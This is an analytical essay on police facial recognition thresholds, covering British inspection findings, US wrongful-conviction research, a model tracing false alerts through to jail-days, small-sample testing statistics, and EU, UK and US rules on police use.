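When the British government published the laboratory figures on bias in the police database in December 2025, the Home Office's *Summary* said the police were confident that their training, processes and working practices protected the public from that bias. The Home Office also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine the matter, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator.

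The inspectorate reported in November 2026 on police forces and the National Crime Agency. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without doing enough checks. Police also didn't always record their use of the software, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Some forces still held custody photographs they should have deleted, which increases the number of people a search could wrongly match.

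"In some cases" could mean a handful or thousands, but the finding still undermines the Home Office's defence, because the safeguard was supposed to work in every case. The missing records may matter more in the long run. If a force doesn't record who checked a match and why they accepted it, it can't count how often its checkers are wrong, and its confidence in them is based on not having heard of errors.

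The data protection regulator had reached a similar view in the summer. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the regulator's audits of a sample of forces in England and Wales found mixed compliance, and that it called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use face recognition.

### The police case that checks usually work

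The Home Office also says that face recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Defenders can add that the software is more accurate than experts in some older forensic fields. Cuellar and colleagues list a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent for face recognition on good images, 0.1 per cent for fingerprint comparison and about 1 per cent for firearms, though they warn that critics dispute the methods behind these figures. If the face recognition rate applies to each pair of faces, a search of 19 million photographs would still return about 19 false matches.

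The record of live cameras is better evidence. A South Wales Police representative, quoted by Computer Weekly, said the force's use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest and had produced no false alerts for several years. London's police had ten false alerts in 2024–25, none of which led to an arrest.

Most of that success comes from the high threshold, though. Because 99.5 per cent of alerts are right before anyone checks them, the checkers have few errors to catch, and ten cases are too few to show how well they catch them. So the London figures can't justify a low threshold elsewhere.

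Officers at a live camera also have a much better way to check a match. They want to know whether the man in front of them is the wanted person on the watchlist, and his name, documents or fingerprints can usually settle that. After a search of stored photographs, the police already know who the candidate is and want to know whether he is the man in the footage. Osorio's identity card would not have helped, because it would have proved only who he was. Investigators need evidence of where the candidate was or what he did, which takes longer to collect and is easier to skip.

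The evidence on stored-photograph searches partly supports the police. The 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 gave staff about 590 lists of possible matches a day to check. If one list in 1,000 had led officers to pursue the wrong person, that would have been about 215 people in the year. Yet forces had reported no wrongful arrests by November 2025, and one came to light two months later. Either the checkers are very good, the police stop most mistakes between the first enquiry and the arrest, or many errors went unrecorded. The inspectors' findings about missing records make the last explanation hard to rule out.

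The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches. If 56 per cent of those searches returned a face, as was the case in England and Wales at the time, staff looked at about 2,240 lists and rejected more than 96 per cent of them. This estimate is rough, but it shows that staff were not approving whatever the software offered.

But so few lists contain the right person that even staff who reject bad lists carefully could produce many wrong leads. About 22 of the 81 leads would be wrong if staff accepted one bad list in 100, and about two if they accepted one in 1,000. Reading the 81 case files could show which rate is closer to the truth, and one analyst could do it in a few weeks.

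## What wrongful conviction data show about errors that are not caught

After police arrest an innocent person on a wrong match, a prosecutor may drop the charge, a defence lawyer may find an alibi the detective missed, a jury may acquit, or an appeal court may overturn the conviction. Researchers have tried to measure how often all of these safeguards fail by estimating the share of convictions that are wrong.

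The share of convictions that are wrong depends on how many innocent people are charged as well as how often courts convict them, so it doesn't by itself give an innocent defendant's chance of being convicted. Suppose 4 per cent of convictions are wrong and courts convict 90 per cent of guilty defendants. If 5 per cent of defendants are innocent, courts must be convicting about 71 per cent of those innocent defendants. If 20 per cent are innocent, courts must be convicting only about 15 per cent of them. A low wrongful conviction rate could therefore mean that trials catch most false accusations, or that police and prosecutors bring few of them.

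If face searches put more innocent people in front of the courts, the share of convictions that are wrong can rise while courts convict innocent and guilty defendants at the same rates as before. Suppose courts convict a third of innocent defendants and 90 per cent of guilty ones. If half the people charged after a face match are innocent, about 27 per cent of the resulting convictions would be wrong.

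### Estimates of the wrongful conviction rate

The best-known estimate concerns death sentences, because lawyers and courts examine those cases more closely than any others. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) covers all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004 the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent. But more than a third had been resentenced to prison, usually for life, and their chance of exoneration then dropped sharply because fewer people were working on their cases.

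Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. In the first ten years they exonerate ten and move 500 others to life sentences, and in the next ten years they exonerate ten of the 490 who remain. The raw exoneration rate is 2 per cent. Survival analysis combines the 1 per cent chance of exoneration in the first decade with the 2 per cent chance in the second, which gives about 3 per cent for someone who stays under threat of execution throughout.

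Gross and colleagues estimated that 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. The method assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues think the people who left were probably more likely to be innocent, since doubts about guilt help a prisoner escape execution, so they call their estimate conservative. It also misses innocent people who would never have been exonerated even after decades of attention. However, a few of the people exonerated may have been guilty, which would make the estimate too high.

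The Virginia estimate exists because a laboratory worker taped swabs and scraps of evidence into her case files, where they survived for decades. After some of these samples cleared several prisoners, the state ordered DNA tests on old cases from 1973 to 1987. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, analysed the results in 2012. It found that among sexual assault convictions, testing ruled out the convicted man and supported his innocence in 8 per cent of all cases, or 15 per cent of those with a clear result. A follow-up study in 2017 put the rate at 11.6 per cent.

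This sample is unusually good because nobody chose the cases for signs of innocence. But a DNA result can't settle a dispute about consent, and it may mislead if the DNA came from someone other than the attacker. The figure also comes from rape investigations that predate DNA testing. Today, that testing would clear many of these men before trial.

The criminologists Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway took a third approach and anonymously asked nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons whether they had committed the crimes they were convicted of. In a 2019 paper, they estimated that 6 per cent of these convictions were wrong, ranging from 2 per cent for drunk driving to 40 per cent for rape. The sampling error on the overall figure is less than one percentage point either way, but whether prisoners tell the truth matters far more. The 40 per cent is more than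 three times the Virginia rate, and although some of the gap may come from disputes about consent, much of it probably comes from guilty prisoners denying their crimes. The 6 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit, and it does not cover people who received probation or a short stay in a local jail.

| Convictions studied | Estimate | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| US death sentences, 1973–2004 | 4.1% (2.8% to 5.2%) | Probably too low, and covers only death sentences |
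| Virginia sexual assaults, 1973–1987 | 11.6% (8% to 15% in the first study) | Predates DNA testing |
| People entering Pennsylvania prisons | 6% | Relies on prisoners' own word |

No study gives a rate for all convictions. In *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know* (2017), Gross, who led the death sentence study, uses its 4.1 per cent estimate as a reference point for other violent crimes but says the overall rate is unknown.

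### What the National Registry of Exonerations contains

Gross also helped found the National Registry of Exonerations. Three American universities run the registry, which lists people who were convicted and later officially cleared after new evidence of innocence emerged. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, count 3,797 cases since 1989. Those people spent a combined 35,457 years in prison, an average of more than nine years each.

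The National Registry of Exonerations' latest annual report lists 97 exonerations in 2025, according to The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). That is the lowest total in any annual report since the one for 2013, but it will grow as the registry learns of more cases. The total for 2024 has risen from 147 to 158. The registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) calculates that the original 147 people lost an average of 13.5 years each, or more than 1,980 years in total.

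The causes vary greatly with the crime. The registry's first report, by Gross and Shaffer (2012), *Exonerations in the United States, 1989–2012*, remains a convenient breakdown, and The Week's *25 years of wrongful convictions* reprints several of its figures:

| Crime | Leading cause | Share of exonerations |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Perjury or false accusation | 64% |
| Rape of an adult | Mistaken identification by a witness | 80% |
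| Robbery | Mistaken identification by a witness | 81% |
| Child sexual abuse | Accusations of crimes that never happened | 74% |

Face searches are most useful for crimes by strangers, such as robbery, where the question is who did it. In those crimes, honest mistakes about identity are the main known cause of wrongful convictions. Face searches are of little use when a child accuses a relative.

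Mistaken identification played a part in 43 per cent of all cases in the 2012 report but only 27 per cent of the 3,797 cases that Toglia and colleagues count. The drop may reflect a change in the mix of cases rather than better identifications by witnesses, because the registry has since added many victims of corrupt police, including more than 200 people whom a Chicago sergeant and his fellow officers framed for drug or weapon possession. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* finds mistaken identification in 70 per cent of 364 DNA exonerations, which were largely rape cases.

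Official misconduct was a factor in 70 of the 97 exonerations in 2025. In 55 of them, officials had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defendant, according to the extract in Levy (2026), in *National Registry*. Such cases are easier to overturn because a lawyer who finds the hidden evidence can show it to a judge. An officer who accepts a wrong face match in good faith leaves no such evidence to find, so the resulting wrongful convictions may be harder to discover than the registry's cases suggest.

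### Race and competing explanations

Black people are about 14 per cent of the American population and 54 per cent of the people in the registry. The registry's 2022 report on race estimates that innocent Black people are about seven times as likely as innocent white people to be wrongly convicted of a serious crime. Gross attributes the gap partly to higher rates of offending in Black communities and partly to discrimination.

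Different base rates can produce such a gap even if the courts treat everyone alike, as in the COMPAS dispute. But then the same share of convictions should be wrong in each group, and that doesn't seem to be the case. In 2017 the registry reported that Black people made up 40 per cent of prisoners serving time for murder and 50 per cent of people exonerated of murder. A Black prisoner convicted of murder was therefore about 50 per cent more likely to be innocent than other prisoners convicted of murder.

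That comparison assumes that innocent prisoners of every race are equally likely to be exonerated. Toglia and colleagues doubt that this was true in the past. They attribute white prisoners' larger share of exonerations before 1989 to better access to lawyers and courts. The pattern reversed after DNA testing and innocence organisations gave more prisoners a chance at exoneration. If those organisations now concentrate on cities where most prisoners are Black, the comparison could exaggerate the gap.

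For sexual assault, white victims' misidentification of Black attackers explains much of the difference. According to the registry's 2017 report, assaults by Black men on white women are a small minority of all sexual assaults but half of those in which a misidentified defendant was later exonerated. In the Innocence Project's DNA cases, 41 per cent of the misidentifications were cross-racial.

Poor police procedure can make eyewitness errors more likely. In 1985, police in Lubbock, Texas, showed photographs of six Black men to a white student who had been raped. Five of the photographs were black and white side views. The sixth, a colour picture taken from the front, showed Timothy Cole, an innocent student. She picked him, then identified him again in a live lineup and at trial. Cole was convicted and died in prison in 1999.

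The racial gap in drug cases needs another explanation, since Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates. It probably reflects where police search and whom they stop, so better face matching would not reduce it.

### Innocent people who plead guilty

By October 2016, 17 per cent of the 1,900 people in the National Registry of Exonerations had pleaded guilty. Pleas account for more than 90 per cent of American criminal cases, so either innocent people plead guilty much less often than guilty people do, or those who plead guilty are rarely exonerated, and probably both are true. A plea leaves no trial record to challenge and usually brings a shorter sentence, which gives lawyers less reason to reopen the case.

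For several years, people in Houston pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested what police found on them. When the laboratory eventually did the tests, it found no illegal drugs in somewhere between 140 and 200 cases, depending on the registry report. Other places seldom test after a plea, so similar errors there would usually go undiscovered. From the Houston cases, Gross infers that thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of innocent Americans a year plead guilty to minor crimes to avoid a long wait in jail.

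Faulty software can also lead innocent people to plead guilty. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after its Horizon accounting system reported shortfalls that didn't exist. The British registry of wrongful convictions includes 97 of these cases, and 77 of the defendants had pleaded guilty. They knew they hadn't stolen anything, but they couldn't prove that the computer was wrong. If a face search wrongly places a man at a crime scene, he has a better chance of clearing himself, because he may be able to show that he was somewhere else.

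### Why minor errors disappear

Misdemeanors (minor crimes, usually punishable by no more than a year in jail) make up at least 80 per cent of criminal convictions but only 4 per cent of the exonerations Gross analysed. On those figures, a felony conviction is about 100 times as likely as a misdemeanor conviction to end in exoneration. One of the 147 exonerations in the 2024 report was for a misdemeanor.

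The most likely reason is that few people investigate these convictions. Exonerations typically take years of work, and someone serving 60 days is released before a lawyer could begin. Innocence organisations understandably prioritise people serving life sentences. Wassillie Gregory, who pleaded guilty to harassing a police officer in Alaska in 2014, cleared his name within a year only because a surveillance camera had filmed the officer slamming him onto the pavement.

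Some exonerations go unnoticed even in serious cases. Detroit prosecutors freed Rayshard Futrell in 2010 after his appeal lawyer found a video showing that he and the murderer wore different clothes, and no newspaper reported it. The registry added 1,027 exonerations between its first report and October 2016, and 428 of them had already happened when that report came out.

The registry does not include arrests and detentions that end without a conviction. Robert Dillon spent a night in jail and months under prosecution, but he can't appear in it because prosecutors dropped his case. Most of the harm from AI alerts probably comes from such arrests and detentions, so even a complete record of wrongful convictions would miss it.

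### From 1,000 false alerts to a conviction

No published study follows innocent people from a false alert to the end of their cases, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that software returns the wrong person 1,000 times:

| Step | Assumed rate | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst accepts the match and detectives pursue it | 4% | 40 |
| Police arrest the person | 25% | 10 |
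| A court detains the person for a month | 50% | 5 |
| A plea or trial ends in conviction | 30% of those detained, 10% of the others | 2 |

The 4 per cent is roughly the share of lists that Scottish staff accepted. It treats all of their matches as wrong, so it is pessimistic for that force. The arrest and detention rates are guesses. The gap between 30 and 10 per cent reflects the finding that detention leads more people to plead guilty. Innocent people also confess. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* covers 95 forensic psychiatric patients whom police had interviewed about something they hadn't done. Of these, 24 said they had falsely confessed at least once, and 15 of those said a court had convicted them. These patients are far from typical, but their answers make a conviction rate of zero hard to believe.

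Suppose we measure harm in days in jail, counting an arrest as one day, a detention as 30 days including the day of arrest, and a conviction as another 180. The 1,000 false alerts then lead to 10 + 145 + 360 = 515 days in jail, and the two convictions account for 70 per cent of the total.

The next table changes one rate at a time:

| Rate changed | Range | Convictions | Jail-days |
|---|---|---|---|
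| Analyst accepts a wrong match | 1% to 30% | 0.5 to 15 | 130 to 3,900 |
| Police arrest someone they pursue | 5% to 75% | 0.4 to 6 | 100 to 1,500 |
| Court detains an arrested person | 20% to 80% | 1.4 to 2.6 | 320 to 710 |
| Court convicts a detained person | 10% to 50% | 1 to 3 | 340 to 700 |

The analyst's check matters most, followed by the decision to arrest. This is partly because their ranges, which are also assumptions, are wider. But halving the share of wrong matches that analysts accept also halves all the later harm, while halving the detention rate reduces it by only about a third. Similarly, Albright and colleagues describe a model by Bill Thompson in which small reductions in the evidence a forensic examiner needs to declare a match can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

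A witness is also unusually likely to pick out the lookalikes who pass the first check. If police treat a witness's choice as enough for an arrest, the arrest rate should therefore be set near the top of its range.

British figures suggest the starting assumptions are too pessimistic for some forces. If most of the roughly 215,000 lists that British searches produced in the year to March 2026 contained only the wrong people, the rates in the first table would imply well over 1,000 wrongful arrests. Only one has become public, though others could be missing because of the gaps in police records.

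### Do exonerations prove that the system corrects itself?

In 1923 the American judge Learned Hand called the ghost of the innocent man convicted "an unreal dream". DNA testing ended that confidence, but some people still defend a more careful version of his view. They argue that each exoneration shows that courts eventually find their mistakes, and that exonerations are very rare relative to convictions. The Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate at 0.027 percent of felony convictions, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *In a More Rational World, 4.1 Percent of People Sentenced to Death*.

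Scalia was quoting a prosecutor who started from about 340 exonerations in *Exonerations in the United States 1989 Through 2003*, an earlier study that Gross led. The prosecutor raised the number to 4,000 to be generous and divided it by 15 million felony convictions. This calculation treats every unchecked conviction as correct, but nearly all the known exonerations were for murder and rape, while most felony convictions are for crimes that almost nobody reinvestigates.

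Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center that 138 of the nearly 8,500 people sentenced to death since 1973 had been exonerated, and that his study implied more than 200 others were innocent. On those figures, the courts seem to have caught about 40 per cent of these wrongful convictions by 2014, even though death penalty cases get the most scrutiny.

Ordinary appeals do little of this work, because American appeal courts mostly ask whether the trial followed the rules. When researchers looked back at the first 200 people cleared by DNA, they found that appeal courts had given only 28 of them any relief, Toglia and colleagues report. In the other cases the judges upheld the conviction, often citing "overwhelming" evidence of guilt. (People whom an appeal had already freed for good would not be in this group, so it makes appeals look somewhat worse than they are.)

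Many corrections depend on luck. Timothy Cole went to prison for a rape that another man committed. That man wrote to the authorities to confess in 1995, while Cole was still alive, but they ignored him. Edward Carter served 35 years for a rape in Detroit that happened while he was in custody for theft. The biological evidence was gone, but a police officer, on his own initiative, ran the fingerprints from the scene through an FBI database and found that they belonged to a convicted sex offender.

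Wrongful conviction rates from the 1970s and 1980s may well be too high for today's murder and rape cases. DNA tests now clear many suspects before anyone charges them, and specialist units in prosecutors' offices and innocence organisations took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations in the 2024 report. But neither reform helps much in a case that rests on a blurred picture of someone passing a bad cheque, because there is usually no DNA to test and the sentence is too short to attract a specialist unit.

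### What the figures add to a cost ratio

Wrongful conviction data can't supply a ratio of harm between the two errors, because the registry counts only one of them. It omits the guilty people whom police never found or juries acquitted. The average sentence in the registry also can't represent the harm of a typical wrongful arrest, because the registry covers only people whom a court convicted, and mostly those with sentences long enough for somebody to reopen the case.

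The data do show how much a rare wrongful conviction can add to the expected harm of a routine arrest. The average person in the registry lost about 3,400 days. If one wrongful arrest in 1,000 ended that way, the expected harm of each wrongful arrest would rise by 3.4 jail-days, from 1 to 4.4 for a one-day arrest. With the earlier estimate of 0.75 jail-days for a missed offender, the cost ratio would rise from 1.3 to 5.9, and the threshold from 57 to 85 per cent. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the threshold would barely change. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so a police force that ignores the possibility is in effect assuming that the risk is tiny.

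When police close a case after arresting the wrong person, the real criminal can remain free. Gross writes that in many of the registry's cases, the real criminals went on to rape or kill other people while an innocent person was in prison.

The chain from alert to conviction suggests how much jail time to expect from a false alert before anyone has checked it. At the starting rates, 1,000 false alerts lead to 515 jail-days, or about half a day each. If a miss counts as 0.75 jail-days, sending a match to an analyst would be justified when the match is at least 41 per cent likely to be right, assuming that analysts accept every correct match. If analysts wrongly accept 30 per cent of false matches, each false alert leads to 3.9 jail-days on average and the threshold rises to 84 per cent.

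## Setting, testing and revising a threshold

Whoever runs an alert system has to turn rough estimates of harm and probability into one threshold. The steps below are in this order because most of them depend on the result of an earlier step, and because a different order would make it easier to cheat.

1. Write down what officers may do when an alert arrives, and what they may do only with more evidence. The harm of a false positive depends on the action, and the action has to fit what the match proves. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, according to the Home Office, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification rules. Even if every match was correct, only 8 per cent of the stops ended in an arrest, so a match alone justified a conversation and little more.

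2. Publish the cost ratio before anyone sees the test results. Every threshold implies a ratio, so refusing to state one only hides it. Officials who see the results first can also work backwards and announce whichever ratio gives the threshold they already wanted. A range will do, since in the invented crowd any ratio from about 3.3 to 40 led to the same setting.

3. Convert scores to probabilities using the force's own images. Testers can take old cases in which fingerprints or DNA established who the person was, run the original picture with and without him in the database, and count how often each range of scores was right. They should leave out cases that face recognition helped to solve, because those include none of the people it missed. They also need an estimate of the base rate at the place of use.

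4. Compare the groups at the same scores, including combinations such as black women, since an average can hide a badly served group. This requires data on ethnicity, which privacy law often restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the bloc's AI Act, lets police forces use such data to look for bias under strict conditions, but doesn't oblige them to look.

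5. Choose the lowest threshold at which even the weakest alerts meet the required probability for the worst-served group. The evidence has to be strong enough to rule out luck. At a cost ratio of 10, testers would need 32 correct alerts in a row from just above the threshold to be 95 per cent confident. At a ratio of 100 they would need about 300.

6. Audit the system on dates fixed in advance, and again whenever the software, the database or the location changes. Anyone who wants to lower the threshold should have to bring counts of both errors. Complaints about lost leads, like those that led British police chiefs to reverse their 2024 increase, aren't enough.

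### What a test on 60 people can prove

If software has a false positive rate of *p*, the chance that it makes no false match in *n* independent searches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So software that makes no false match in 300 searches could still have a false positive rate of about 1 per cent.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police database software included 60 Black women. If each woman supplied the average number of pictures, they account for about 590 of the searches for people who weren't in the database. None of these searches returned a false match at a threshold of 0.90. But ten pictures of one woman aren't ten independent trials, because if one picture of her resembles a stranger in the database, the others probably do too.

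The laboratory's own figures suggest how much the repetition matters. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. With 590 independent searches, the standard error would have been 1.2 points. About 130 independent searches would give a standard error of 2.6 points.

| How to count the searches | Independent searches | Highest rate that a clean run allows |
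|---|---|---|
| Every picture counts separately | 590 | 0.5% |
| As the laboratory's standard error implies | 130 | 2.3% |
| Each woman counts once | 60 | 4.9% |

The middle row is the most realistic, although the pictures may overlap more or less at 0.90 than at 0.80. At that rate, 1,000 searches for Black women who aren't in the database could return 23 strangers. The real database is much larger, which would probably raise that number.

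A tester can also get no false positives by accident, if she sets the threshold just above the highest score among the 60 innocent people in her test. The next innocent person still has a one in 61 chance of scoring higher than all 60, so the expected false positive rate is about 1.6 per cent. The threshold therefore needs a second test on new people.

Small groups make it even harder to compare error rates. Suppose the software wrongly matches nobody in one group of 60 people and five people in another group of 60. The observed rates are 0 and 8.3 per cent. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, a gap this large would turn up by chance nearly 6 per cent of the time if the two groups really had the same rate. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 per cent, so a police force could truthfully report "no statistically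 significant difference" even though the second group's true rate could be as high as 18 per cent.

If the true rates were 2 and 8 per cent, a test with 60 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in seven. A force that wants to claim equal treatment should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and then test enough people to rule out anything larger. With 60 people in each group, even a test with no errors can't rule out a gap of four or five points.

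Testing more volunteers would fix the sampling error, but a studio photograph would still differ from a frame from a shop camera. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, cites tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The best algorithms did very well on controlled mugshots, but the same algorithms had error rates above 20 per cent on side views, poor webcam images and pictures from kiosks. EPIC adds that those tests don't regularly include the blurred or badly lit stills that investigators often have.

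### The errors nobody hears about

After the launch, a police force learns mainly from the mistakes it hears about. An analyst who rejects a wrong face match in seconds has little reason to record it. When a prosecutor drops a charge, the file may close without any note that software supplied the name. Most missed offenders also go unnoticed, but a case is widely reported if someone kills and reporters find that a system had already flagged the killer, as happened with the ChatGPT account in British Columbia.

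This can change a threshold without changing anyone's values. Suppose a force treats a false positive as *r* times as bad as a miss, but hears about only a share *f* of the harm from false positives and a share *m* of the harm from misses. It will then behave as if its cost ratio were

*r* × *f* ÷ *m*

If a force considers a false positive ten times as harmful as a miss, but learns of only one-twentieth of the harm from false positives and half of the harm from misses, it will act as if the two errors were equally harmful. At its next review, it will think a threshold of 50 per cent is right, when its own values imply 91 per cent.

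Live cameras may have the opposite problem, since officers record stops caused by false alerts but not the wanted people the cameras miss. This feedback would push the threshold up, so a force needs to know which errors it isn't counting.

Software that keeps learning can also learn errors from its users. If an officer wrongly confirms a match and the developer trains the next version on it, the software learns to treat two different people as the same person. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems that learn in use to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

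Testers can measure both kinds of error directly by using planted non-matches and police staff whose faces are on a test watchlist, because they already know who should match. These tests don't show what happens to real people after an alert, so a force also needs a log that tracks every alert through to its outcome: dismissed, questioned, arrested, charged, dropped or convicted.

Virginia shows how such a log can fail. A 2022 law required police to publish the numbers of face searches, candidate lists, leads and closed cases each year. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. In its survey, three of the 154 departments analyzed said they had used the technology. Two had withheld their data because of ongoing investigations, as the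 law allowed, and the third didn't know about the requirement.

Most of the other departments said they couldn't afford the software or had never considered it, so there may have been little to report. But the required list also had no entry for leads that turned out to be wrong, so a department could have complied fully while publishing its successes and none of its errors.

British records have gaps too. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the data protection regulator made 107 recommendations to the five forces it audited, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The regulator wants clearer records of where images come from and better checks on accuracy.

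Compensation would give people a reason to report errors that the police don't record. A force could pay a fixed sum for every hour it wrongly held someone because of an alert, and each claim would create a record. Payment would also be fair, since the person was harmed for the sake of everybody else's safety. People can claim only if they know that software led the police to them, so the force would have to tell them. Because a force that pays for its mistakes has a motive to deny them, somebody outside it should decide the claims.

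### Who should choose

Police officers know roughly how many wanted people pass a camera, what other ways they have of finding them, and what happened the last time the threshold changed. They can also change the threshold within a day. But they hear much more often from colleagues who have lost leads than from people the software wrongly matched.

British police forces choose their own thresholds for live facial recognition and don't need a judge's permission to lower them. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework". Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police raised their minimum from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales Police also use 0.64 and require "a full rationale" for going lower. Essex Police used 55,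 on another product's scale.

The manufacturer's default setting is a reasonable starting point, because the manufacturer understands the score scale better than its customers do and has usually tested the software on far more faces. But the manufacturer can't know the base rate on a particular street or how roughly officers will treat the people the software flags, and its contract may reward it for avoiding misses, as New York's gunshot detection contract did. It is better placed to publish the error rates at every threshold than to choose the threshold.

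A regulator is probably the best body to run the tests, because it isn't trying to catch anyone, can compare forces and can employ statisticians that a small force couldn't afford. But nobody elected it to decide how many innocent people officers may stop for each offender they catch. It can also act only on what it knows, as the late disclosure of bias in the British police database showed.

Legislatures exist to settle questions such as whose liberty to risk for whose safety, and statutes keep binding the police after the public has lost interest. However, legislators may write the wrong number into law. The Code of Virginia's *§ 52-4.5*, which covered the state police until 1 July 2026, required algorithms to find at least 98 per cent of true matches in a relevant NIST test and to perform almost equally well across demographic groups, but it set no limit on false positives.

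In the British laboratory tests, the old police software found 99.8 per cent of the right people at a threshold of 0.70, but it returned a stranger in a third of the searches that had no right answer. At 0.85 it found 97.4 per cent and returned a stranger in one such search in 500. A rule requiring the software to find at least 98 per cent of the right people would allow the first setting and rule out the second, even though the first returned strangers far more often.

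The decision is best divided among the legislature, the regulator and the police. The legislature could list the permitted actions and set a minimum probability for each, for example that an alert must be at least 90 per cent likely to be right before officers detain someone because of it. Unlike a score, a probability means the same thing when the software changes. The regulator could then work out which threshold score meets the minimum for each product and place. Police could raise the threshold score whenever they liked, but would need the regulator's consent to lower it.

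### The rules so far

The European Union's AI Act, which has the most detailed rules, classifies most police face recognition as high-risk. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and the supplier must declare the level in the instructions. A system with a high false positive rate could therefore comply if the supplier declared the rate and could defend it as appropriate.

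The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, and that its design help them avoid relying on it too much. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. An explanatory passage of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows one of them to be the person operating the system, so the two need not be very independent. EU or national law can also exempt the police from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a mistake leads to an arrest.

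The European Commission's *Article 26* covers searches of recorded images. Police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because of a match, which leaves courts to decide how much extra evidence is enough. Police must record each use in the case file, send regulators annual reports and keep the system's logs for at least six months. They also need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, as in an ordinary search for an unknown robber.

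None of these duties applies yet. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this category. The EU postponed it from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which the law firm Kennedys published before the EU adopted the delay, gives August 2030 as the final deadline for systems that public authorities use.

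Britain announced its own framework on 4 November 2026. The Home Office plans mandatory independent tests for bias, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology. Police would be allowed to use live cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes these as high-level proposals, and the government still has to put them into law.

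The announcement includes neither the cost ratio nor the threshold. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks who will judge whether each technology works and is acceptable, how national standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

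American rules on facial recognition vary by place. The *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with specific laws. Several of these laws focus on what a match can prove and set no threshold. Maryland's *Senate Bill 182* bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause and requires additional, independently obtained evidence.

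The meaning of "independently" matters because a witness shown someone who resembles the perpetrator is likely to pick him. The ACLU of Maryland told the state police in 2024 that a lineup following a face match isn't enough for probable cause. The Maryland State Police's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) forbids officers to tell a witness before a lineup that face recognition led them to the suspect. This keeps the software's result from swaying the witness, but she may still pick the suspect because of the resemblance.

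Virginia's law went further and kept facial recognition matches out of warrant applications, while letting defendants use them as evidence of innocence. That forces detectives to find other evidence, but it could also keep the judge from learning that police ran a face search first. A safer rule would require police to disclose the match and forbid the judge to count it toward probable cause.

### Banning a use instead of tuning it

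EPIC argues that face recognition would still be dangerous, and in some ways more dangerous, if it were perfectly accurate for everyone. Police could follow anybody through a city or identify everyone at a protest, and people would stay away from lawful protests out of fear. No threshold can reduce this harm, because it comes from correct matches and from the scanning itself.

The cost rule can include a harm of this kind. In the invented crowd of a million people, the best threshold at a cost ratio of 10 finds 40 wanted people and raises one false alert, a net benefit equal to 30 prevented misses. If a miss is as bad as 0.75 days in jail, the cameras do more harm than good at every threshold when being scanned is, on average, worse than about two seconds in jail. If the police would otherwise never find these people, so that a miss is as bad as 45 days in jail, that limit rises to about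 two minutes. Many passers-by would say that a scan does them no harm, but for someone who gives up going to demonstrations, the harm is much worse than two minutes in jail.

Distrust is another reason for a ban, since outsiders can check compliance with a ban more easily than with a threshold. But bans don't always last. The New Orleans city council lifted one after violent crime rose, and EPIC cites a finding from about a year later that the technology was rarely associated with arrests.

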